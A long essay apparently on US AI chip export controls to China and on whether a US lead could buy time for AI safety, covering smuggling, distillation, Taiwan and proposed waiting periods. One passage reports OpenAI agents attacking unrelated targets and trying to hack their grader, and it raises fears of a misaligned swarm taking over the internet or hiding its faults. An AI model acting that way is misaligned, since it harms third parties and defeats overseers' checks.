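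Under President Trump the policy changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government in effect banned the H20 by requiring a licence to sell it, and in July it reversed the decision. Security experts and officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter that Phenomenal World (2025) quotes. In December, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the sales.

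The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law in January. Until then BIS had refused licences for such chips by default, but now it would judge each application separately. Exporters had to certify that American customers would not face delays, that the buyer would keep out unauthorised users, and that shipments of a chip to China would not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

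Very few H200s reached China at first. In July a senior official told Congress that exports had been "minimal". In August, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) cited a newspaper report that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each. Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside mainland China, to help Chinese chipmakers grow.

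By November, sales under the permission appeared to have nearly stopped. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported, citing records published by a congressional committee, that BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested for Chinese companies. The committee's chairman said two of the buyers named in Nvidia's applications were suspected "smuggling fronts". That same week, Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them, and gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the chips cost about $30,000 each, those sales would amount to 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

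The other big change in November concerned renting. Since 2023, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had needed a licence to buy advanced chips, but Chinese companies could still rent time on chips in other people's data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule that closed this route on 19 November. With it, the position in December 2026 is roughly this:

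- Nobody may sell China Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.
- Companies may apply for licences to sell H200s and weaker chips, but Nvidia has stopped shipping them.
- Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give Chinese companies a "significant" amount of compute. The threshold is 12 million on the government's scale of processing performance. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so this is about 760 of them. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.
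- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for many American-owned customers, because BIS thinks people divert chips from there to China.
- Chinese chip designers will find it harder to have their chips made in foreign factories.

The United States may tighten its export rules further. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) lists five bills in Congress that would do so, and in late November a White House adviser said the government would restrict sales more if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

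### What effective altruists asked in 2022

Clare's post ended by asking how far the controls would slow China down, whether they would make war more or less likely, and whether they would damage cooperation on other dangers, such as pandemics and climate change. He was unsure about all three. He couldn't tell whether the controls would delay Chinese AI by years or decades, and he thought they might eventually produce a powerful Chinese AI industry with no ties to the United States.

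A commenter called aogara replied that he expected the controls to slow Chinese AI by a few years but also to reduce American influence over it. A country that sells chips can threaten to stop unless the buyer adopts safety standards, but it loses that leverage once it stops selling. Because aogara thought that China "more or less does not care" about existential risk from AI, he saw a benefit in slowing its progress and a harm in losing influence over it, and he couldn't say which mattered more. He suggested that people who expect advanced AI to take longer should care more about keeping the influence.

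Another commenter, ofer, asked for evidence that Beijing cared less than Washington. He cited principles that a Beijing research institute published in 2019, which called for avoiding a "malicious AI race" and studying the potential risks of superintelligence. Aogara conceded that the answer was unclear. Geoffrey Miller, who had taught online classes at a Chinese university, worried that the United States was using the controls to tell China it was in an arms race, which seemed likely to make China spend more on AI.

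Four years later there is some evidence on each of these points, though less than one would like.

### Have the controls slowed China?

Export controls have probably slowed China's progress in chips a good deal and its progress in AI models much less. In *AI American Dream*, Feith estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and he thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's latest chip, which had been on sale for three months when he wrote, still lagged behind one that Nvidia released in 2022. Feith attributes much of this gap to the controls.

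The gap between American and Chinese AI models is small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model (one anybody can download), which comes from China, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI had put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues rated the United States and its allies dominant in semiconductors but only at parity with China in AI models.

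Any prediction made in 2022 that China would be years behind by now was wrong, at least for released models. This doesn't prove that the controls failed, because without them China might be level or ahead. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models, and a model can do well on benchmarks without being as good at real work. Still, a lead of three to seven months gives the leader little time to make AI safe, even if it chose to use the time that way.

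#### Smuggling

The gap is small partly because many chips get through. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip and its share of the server draw 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips, more than BIS approved and many times more than Nvidia seems to have delivered legally. Renting chips was also a large business. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud contracts that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule.

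Enforcement has been patchy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying chips to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The government put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only in late November, after the story came out.

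Evasion of the export controls reduces the US lead in AI and also worsens the trade-off between safety and the risk of war. China reacts to the policy Washington announces, but the delay to Chinese AI depends on how many chips the controls actually block. A ban that is partly evaded therefore creates most of the hostility of a fully enforced one but only part of the safety benefit.

#### Distillation

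Chinese developers can also learn from American models without having the chips that trained them. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model produces answers or worked solutions, and developers use these to train a smaller "student" model. For example, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model made by Alibaba. The team could reuse each answer without paying for it again.

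AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official has an interest in blaming copying, and the other two may have an interest in denying it. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how much it has contributed to narrowing the gap.

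If distillation explains most of China's catching up, cutting off more chips will do little to widen the gap in models until American companies also find ways to prevent distillation. But a distilled model tends to stay behind the model it learns from, so a rival that catches up this way will be close behind the leader but may find it hard to overtake. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

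#### Chinese chip production

Critics say the controls made China build its own chip industry. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the controls gained time but argues that they also promoted an independent Chinese industry. According to AI Central, a newsletter, each American reversal taught Chinese planners that Washington could cut off chips at any moment. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Chinese chips dominated the domestic market by August 2026.

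American Compass replies that China already had a motive to make its own advanced chips. China set up national chip funds in 2014 and 2019, before the controls began. The third fund, set up in 2024, had $47.5 billion, about as much as the first two combined. China would have tried to make its own advanced chips anyway, but the controls probably made it try harder.

Much depends on this in Rhodium's scenarios. The table gives its estimates of how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030.

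| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with rented access through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If American policy has no effect on Chinese production, strict enforcement gives a bigger lead whether that production grows slowly or fast. But if strict enforcement causes the fast growth, the choice is between loose controls with slow growth and strict controls with fast growth. Both give a fivefold lead in 2030, though strict controls give a bigger lead before then, 12-fold rather than sevenfold in 2027.

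These are one consultancy's scenarios, but the pattern is believable. Cutting off chips works quickly, and any backfire would come years later because factories take years to build. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 can therefore mostly ignore Chinese self-reliance, while someone who expects it in 2040 should worry about it a lot.

### Taiwan and the risk of war

Clare saw one argument that the controls make war more likely and one that they make it less likely. If two countries stop trading in critical goods, a war would disrupt their supply chains less, so they have less reason to avoid it. On the other hand, the moment when one great power overtakes another may be especially dangerous, and controls that slow China delay that moment. But holding China back may also convince its leaders that their position will only get worse, which would give them a motive for a preventive attack.

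Both arguments bear most directly on Taiwan, because TSMC's most important factories are there. Invading to seize them, as people often say China might, would be a poor way to get chips. The factories need machines, parts, chemicals and software from the United States, Japan and Europe, and engineers who may have fled. Even if the factories survived an invasion, they would probably stop working soon afterward.

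A more serious worry is that China has less and less to lose if Taiwan's chip factories stop. When Chinese companies could still buy TSMC's best chips, a war would have cut off their supply. The 2022 rules removed much of that reason for restraint, and the November 2026 rule removes more by making it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories. The American AI industry still depends on Taiwan. If Chinese leaders came to believe that AI would decide who runs the world, they might notice that a war over Taiwan would hurt American AI much more than their own.

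This is only one consideration among many. China claimed Taiwan for decades before anybody made advanced chips there, and it would lose a great deal of other trade by invading even if no chips were at stake. The worry will also shrink as TSMC and others build more factories in the United States. The controls probably reduce slightly what China would lose in a war over Taiwan, but nobody has a good way to estimate by how much.

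Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, has argued that tighter controls speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American compute. That dependence would give China something to lose from a war. Supporters of controls answer that the chips would strengthen a country the United States might have to fight. They also point out that chips keep working for years, unlike oil, which is used up when burned, so China could buy a large stock and then start the war. Renting compute to China avoids this problem because the owner can switch it off the same day, which makes renting a better way than selling to keep the peace through trade in chips.

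#### Does trade prevent war?

The evidence that economic ties promote peace is, as Clare wrote, "surprisingly mixed". John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in 1997 that pairs of countries that depended more on trade with each other had fewer armed disputes between 1950 and 1985. A year earlier, Katherine Barbieri had found nearly the opposite for 1870 to 1938, when close economic ties were associated with more disputes. In 2008, Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig offered a way to reconcile such results. In their data, trade between two countries made war between them less likely, but trade with other countries made it more likely, because a country with many other partners loses less by fighting one of them.

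Cause and effect are hard to separate in all such studies, since countries that expect to fight may stop trading first. With that caveat, the 2008 result suggests that the controls could raise the risk of war in two ways, by reducing trade between the United States and China and by pushing China towards other suppliers.

Japan in 1941 is the case that should most worry supporters of controls. In July the United States froze Japanese assets, which in practice cut off most of Japan's oil. Japanese leaders saw that their navy would run out of fuel, and in December they attacked. This fits Tse's point about leaders who expect to lose their trade. But China's position is much less desperate. It makes some of its own chips, has a large stock of foreign ones, and its armed forces can operate without Nvidia's latest chips. The two cases would be more alike if the restrictions were tighter and leaders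 thought AI was as vital as oil.

### Lost leverage and other kinds of cooperation

Aogara's point about leverage was sound in theory, but the United States has hardly tried to use chips this way. The conditions that BIS attached to H200 sales in January 2026 protect American customers and keep out unauthorised users. None requires the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities or to follow any safety standard. Washington has instead used the controls to bargain for money and better trade relations. By banning sales, the United States gave up a chance to press for safety, but nobody in government seemed eager to take it.

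The leverage from chip exports may also be shrinking on its own. In August Beijing was itself limiting imports of H200s, so threatening to withhold them would put little pressure on China. China may care more about the best chips, which Washington refuses to sell, or about rented compute, which became much harder to get in November. An American government that wanted to trade compute for safety would probably have to offer one of those.

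There is better evidence that export controls provoke retaliation. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. The next month China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers everywhere need. After a summit, the two governments suspended these measures for a year. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) records the American suspension. Such a dispute can quickly spread beyond chips, but the two governments were able to back down from this one.

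American officials now take this danger into account. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) describes a report that the Commerce Department held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tension with Beijing. Rhodium thinks fear of retaliation is one reason the United States will probably keep its controls somewhere between strict and loose.

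There is little evidence about cooperation on other risks. China broke off climate talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and agreed to resume them in November, five weeks after the chip rules came out. The visit therefore disrupted climate cooperation more than the chip rules did. In July 2026, officials from the two countries also met in Chengdu to discuss distillation, though the Chinese side defended the practice and made no concrete commitments. These cases don't show what the relationship would have been like without the controls, but they make it hard to believe that the controls ruled out cooperation altogether.

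### Broad and narrow controls

The Biden administration described its policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that the yard has grown as officials have come to treat AI, biotechnology and green technology as matters of national security, which brings whole supply chains under the controls.

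Export controls tend to spread because narrow rules leave gaps. The ban on military sales failed because the US government couldn't tell military buyers from civilian ones. Nvidia designed chips to fit under the first limits, and Chinese companies rented access to chips they couldn't buy. Each time, the government widened the rules to close the gap. The 2026 rule reaches data centres in Brazil, and it is hard to see where the expansion would naturally stop.

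Broad controls annoy allies and other countries whose help Washington needs. The more of China's economy the controls affect, the more they look like an attempt to keep the country poor. A Chinese official could believe that a limit on huge training runs is about dangerous AI, but few officials would believe that about a limit on green technology.

Export controls meant to make AI safer should target large concentrations of compute, since the danger comes mainly from these. The threshold in the November rule is a step in this direction because it exempts small customers. But 760 H200s is a small cluster by the standards of leading developers, and the rule is based on who the customer is rather than how they use the compute.

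A narrower system could let Chinese companies rent American compute for everyday uses, under inspection, and refuse only the largest training runs. Rhodium's looser scenario, in which Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies, would be a starting point. The United States would keep some leverage, see roughly what Chinese developers were doing, and be able to reverse the policy easily. But the policy would also shrink the American lead, by Rhodium's estimates, and free Chinese companies to use their own chips for the training runs that Americans refused to host. Rhodium adds that neither a loose policy nor a strict one makes sense until the government puts a stop to smuggling and unregulated renting.

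Controls on chipmaking equipment have little effect this year, but they strongly influence which column of the table the world ends up in. Lifting them later would also help less than it seems, because China will have built replacements for some of the machines by then. People who expect dangerous AI soon have most to gain from controls on chips and rented compute, while those who expect it later have more to gain from equipment controls.

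### Signs that a control is backfiring

Supporters of a control should write down beforehand what they expect it to do, because afterwards almost any result can seem to justify it. If China falls behind, the control is working, and if China catches up, the government must tighten it. Some results would count against a control:

- Chinese factories produce large numbers of chips as good as recent foreign ones, earlier than independent forecasts made before the control took effect. Spending on factories is weaker evidence, because much of that money may go to waste.
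- The compute gap widens for a year or two but the gap between models stays at a few months. The control would then be causing hostility without buying much time. The remedy might be to stop distillation or smuggling, but tightening the same control again would be a mistake.
- Beijing pools its best laboratories in a secret national programme, or declares superintelligence a national goal, and points to the controls as the reason. This would be the worst sign of all for safety. A control that provoked this would have created the race it was supposed to win.
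- Chinese developers drop safety tests and say that they can't spare the compute. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reports Chinese analysts who expect tighter controls to limit access to advanced compute in part, so this could happen even if nobody in Beijing wanted a race.
- China retaliates in unrelated areas, as it did with rare earths, or cancels talks about AI safety. A protest from the foreign ministry means little, since China would object to an effective control too.
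- Chinese companies stop depending on Taiwan's factories while American ones still do.

Some of these signs may have other causes. China might start a national programme because it saw what American AI could do, and Chinese chips might improve because Chinese engineers are good. It helps to look at timing and at whether the change is strongest in the products that the control covers. We learn very little if Chinese companies buy Chinese chips when they can't get H200s. But when Chinese regulators turned H200s away in August 2026, they showed that China's drive for self-reliance will now continue whether or not Washington eases its controls.

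## Keeping a lead and using it to slow down

Slowing down Chinese AI makes nobody safer unless the country in front uses the extra time to be careful. People who want the United States to keep a lead for the sake of safety therefore need a longer plan than a chip ban. It goes roughly like this:

1. A careful actor, such as the United States or an alliance of democracies, can get well ahead in AI.
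2. It can stay ahead despite spies, smugglers and the threat of attack.
3. It will notice when its AI is becoming too dangerous to develop at full speed.
4. It will then slow down, and its lead will be long enough to make the AI safe.
5. With AI that is both safe and powerful, it can negotiate with its rivals from a position of strength.

The conclusion is that people who fear AI should help the careful actor to win.

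The plan works only if all five premises are true. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the plan has about a 33% chance of working. A treaty with China also needs several things to go right, so this doesn't refute the plan. But the plan can fail in an especially bad way. If the careful actor gets ahead and then doesn't slow down, its supporters will have sped up the most dangerous AI project in the world.

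### Two versions of the plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published the best-known version in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and that millions of copies might then make a decade of progress in a year or less. A lead of a few months would then become an enormous military advantage. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with technology a couple of decades ahead of Iraq's crushed its large army and lost few soldiers.

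Aschenbrenner feared that a dictator would build superintelligence first. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stage a coup. With robot police, AI surveillance of every citizen and machines that never disobey, a regime might last forever. He wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets much better, build their data centres in the United States or allied democracies, and eventually join a government project.

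He also thought a lead mattered for safety. If the United States were two years ahead, it could use some of that time for extra alignment research at the most dangerous moment, but with a lead of only two months it would have to press on. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits on superintelligence. He called this outlook "AGI realism".

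Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), under the name "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep adversaries from getting chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with any country that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain. Amodei proposed this because he saw nothing in AI that naturally favours democracy, whereas better propaganda and surveillance clearly help autocrats.

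The entente passage is about making sure that democracies win, and it contains little about using their lead to slow down. Amodei made using the lead this way central to his argument two years later.

### How bad would it be to lose?

Both versions depend heavily on the fear of permanent dictatorship, and a made-up example shows why. Suppose that at a careful pace the United States has a 60% chance of building superintelligence first, and that whoever builds it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins everything. Hurrying raises these chances to 80% and 20%. A good future under American leadership counts as 1 and a catastrophe as 0.

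If a future shaped by Beijing is also worth 0, hurrying is better, by 0.64 to 0.54. If that future is worth 0.5, the two options tie at 0.72, and if it is worth more, the United States should hold back. So two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about racing if they differ on how bad Chinese dominance would be. Aschenbrenner would object that a lead is supposed to reduce the risk of catastrophe by giving the leader time to be cautious, but this only works if the leader does slow down.

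In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it couldn't, coming second would be unpleasant but survivable, and the case for taking large risks to come first would be much weaker. Coming first would also do little for people in China, because their government could still use powerful AI to watch them even if it got the technology a year late, unless the winner was willing to prevent that by force.

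Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman add, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), that winning could endanger democracy in the winning country too. Aschenbrenner answers that American checks and balances have lasted more than two centuries and would restrain the people in charge better than a company's board could. But those checks work partly because a president needs officials and soldiers to cooperate. If obedient machines would free a dictator from that need, they would also free an elected leader from it.

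### Getting ahead and staying there

It is hard to tell in advance which actor will be careful. OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a more careful company. Each group may have been right about its rivals, but the result was three leading developers instead of one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts good safety practices and market pressure makes others copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works better for a company in the lead, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing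 the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is pulling its competitors into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better practices. If even the best existing practices are inadequate, spreading them is not worth speeding up the race to superintelligence.

It is also unclear what a country has to be ahead in. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, pointed out in *The Race to What?* (2026) that one country might have the best model while another has more robots, factories and drones. A higher benchmark score doesn't threaten anyone by itself, but the ability to carry out cyberattacks that the other side couldn't detect or repair would. Someone who says that China must not "lead in AI" should be able to name an advantage of that sort.

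A large and useful lead would also be the most provocative. Katzke and Futerman call this a trap. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If China's government does understand it, China has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the American project before it succeeds. Otherwise, China has less reason to race, which weakens the case for racing against it.

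There is an exception to this trap, because a government could believe something in between. China might, as Mueller suggests, be content to follow the United States and copy what it can. A lead would then be fairly safe as long as China didn't come to expect it to be decisive. That condition is a problem for the strategy, because its supporters keep saying publicly that the lead will be decisive.

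### Noticing the danger and slowing down

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, attacked the entente strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024). He argued that people are much closer to building smarter-than-human AI than to knowing how to control it. He called the contest over AGI a suicide race rather than an arms race, because both sides lose if either one builds it. He proposed that each country set safety standards for its own AI companies, as it does for drug and aircraft makers, and develop AI tools that people can control. Neither government would have to trust the other, because each has a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building something that might kill its citizens.

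Aschenbrenner and Amodei could reply that, on their view, a leader studies its AI as it goes and slows down when it sees trouble. This reply has some support from 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says two things convinced him that AI companies must slow down. One was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

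So a warning did come before a catastrophe, and the head of a leading laboratory responded to it, which is better than many critics of the plan would have predicted. But other people drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke reported that China had dismissed the American warnings as "fearmongering". A more capable system might also hide its faults until it was too late to act on them.

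The leader then has to slow down when its technology is most valuable, and the atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. Fear of a German bomb was a main reason for the Manhattan Project. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, so the United States had a lead of years, but it did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat is usually named as the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience. The United States had other reasons to continue because it was still at war with Japan, but a government in an AI race will have other reasons too. Officials will worry that their estimate of the lead is wrong, and companies will have investors to repay.

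Aschenbrenner replies, fairly, that a short lead makes slowing down even harder. A leader two years ahead might not be careful, but one only two weeks ahead almost certainly won't be. This is a good argument for preferring a long lead, but not for speeding up, since a country can also lengthen its lead by guarding its secrets, and it can give up some speed without falling behind.

### Negotiating from strength

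The last step in the plan is the bargain. Amodei compared it to Atoms for Peace, under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology, and Aschenbrenner compared it to the agreements that limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

The timing of nuclear diplomacy counts against the idea that a lead can get the main rival to give up pursuing the bomb. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, it offered to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace in 1953, after the American monopoly had ended, and the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together. The two countries used their strength to bargain with weaker states.

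Superintelligence might give its owner far more leverage than a few bombs did in 1946. But greater leverage makes the commitment problem worse, since China would have to trust a much stronger country to keep sharing benefits and not interfere. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. An offer made just before an American victory would therefore come when China has most reason to consider desperate measures. Aschenbrenner saw this danger and hoped the offer would defuse it.

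Gideon Futerman had made a broader objection in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that "AGI realism" helps create the race its supporters claim to describe, and makes it harder to present superintelligence as a danger to everyone. He drew on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why states so often fail to treat threats to all of humanity as such. Futerman also co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, so the two works shouldn't be counted as independent criticisms.

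The best reply is that governments would have worked out the military value of AI anyway. The congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project came a few months after Aschenbrenner's essay, which suggests that the message was welcome but not that he caused the call. Defenders of a lead can also point out that softer approaches have not yet persuaded Beijing that loss of control is an urgent problem. That supports having some leverage, but not waiting until it is overwhelming before making an offer.

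### What safety rules cost

Tegmark argues that countries should regulate their own companies, which could reduce a country's lead in AI. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that safety regulation would use up almost none of the American lead. He accepted that the United States was in a race and should win it, and he considered what safety advocates were asking for at the time, mainly that large AI companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties.

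He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run such tests, had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a big company to do the same. Training a next-generation model would cost $25 billion or more, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He added perhaps another 1% for the rules that might come next, such as outside audits and location checks on chips.

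The United States had about ten times as much compute as China. If safety rules raise the cost of training by 2%, an American company that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could instead train one 9.8 times bigger. Alexander equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. On the usual assumption that each doubling of compute adds the same number of months to a lead, the 2% increase would shorten it by three to six days. Even if the rules raised costs by 20%, ten times his estimate, they would shorten the lead by only one to two months.

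He contrasted this with chip exports. According to projections he cited from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. He argued that anyone worried about losing to China should therefore care much more about chip exports than about safety tests. Alexander thought safety rules might even help the United States. Rules that make companies protect their models against hackers also protect those models against Chinese spies, and modest rules now could prevent a panicked overreaction after an accident.

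Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of these points but not with the conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argued that a rule's direct cost is a poor measure of how much it slows an organisation down. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, but in his view it strains the business by much more than that 2.5% share. Compliance slows every round of experiments and may deter talented young researchers. Rules also tend to grow, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the September 2001 attacks.

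Krishnan also doubted Alexander's claim that China mostly doesn't believe in superintelligence and is content to follow. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said he believes in it, and the Chinese government can redirect money very quickly when it changes its mind. Krishnan thinks the downside of safety rules depends on how fast AI takes off, how hard alignment is, how many developers can compete, how much the rules slow them and how soon China can catch up. Every month matters if AI starts to improve itself and China is close behind, but there is time for careful work if progress is gradual and the American advantage in compute lasts.

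Krishnan is right that time is a better measure than money, but his Facebook example is weak evidence about AI. It shows only that he thinks lawyers slow a company down a lot, not by how much. Alexander's 1% did include delay, based on his contacts' guesses. His estimate would have to be very wrong for China to be a good reason to oppose rules about testing and disclosure.

It tells us much less about rules that make companies wait. A waiting period costs almost nothing to administer and can still take months.

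### A three-month lead and a six-week delay

Amodei's September essay set out three steps for "pacing the frontier":

1. AI companies admit outside evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check that the others comply.

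He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment. He had not thought so in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about dangerous ones. But Bauschard reports that he also said democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of Chinese ones.

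On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

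Amodei proposed a law requiring AI companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a voluntary wait of 14 days.

Based on the earlier comparison of released models, Chinese models are about three months behind. The six-week delay uses up about half of that lead, and the proposed wait uses two-thirds or all of it. This arithmetic is too simple, though, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, got very different results when it modelled the same measures. The table shows its median estimates from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

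| Measure | Share of a three-month lead | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 46% | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 15% | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | 66% to 99% | 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |

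Anthropic's longest single delay thus has the smallest effect. Delaying a training run doesn't stop research, because engineers keep improving their methods with the models they already have. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even an effect several times the estimated 2 to 3 days would be small. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new AI model and slows the loop in which AI builds better AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Since both groups relied on the same forecasting model, their agreement is little evidence that it is right.

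The simple comparison also goes wrong about the lead itself, for several reasons:

- It uses released models. If Anthropic keeps its best models back, the public gap shrinks while the real one stays the same. Chinese companies may also have models they haven't released.
- Compute keeps accumulating. Suppose a company's compute doubles every year. After a six-week delay it has about 8% more, so a training run that would have taken 13 weeks takes 12. It gets back one week of the six.
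- Chinese developers learn from American models. If the Americans release better models more slowly, companies that copy them will slow down too.
- Anthropic isn't the United States. When it delays a model, OpenAI and Google can carry on, so the national lead hardly changes. The cost falls on Anthropic's position against its rivals at home, who, Amodei wrote, are "rarely more than a few months apart".
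- A month doesn't always contain the same amount of progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. At that speed a three-month lead is worth what six months used to be.

Most of these corrections make the downsides of slowing down look smaller, but the waiting period is an exception. A law that delayed the most capable American AI by 3.5 to 5 months without affecting China would eliminate a three-month lead. If the true lead is six or seven months, as Epoch AI estimated it was in cybersecurity, one to three and a half months would remain.

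A deeper problem for the strategy is the size of the lead. Amodei wants to slow down by a year or two, and he says democracies can't slow down by more than their lead. By the latest comparisons of released models, that lead is three to seven months, which is too short for even a one-year slowdown and well below the one to two years that Alexander inferred from compute in 2025. A 60-day wait would provide about a third of a one-year slowdown, or a sixth of a two-year one. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, which would make the shortfall much worse. The United States has to either lengthen its lead a great deal, which four years of chip controls have not achieved for models, or get China to slow down as well.

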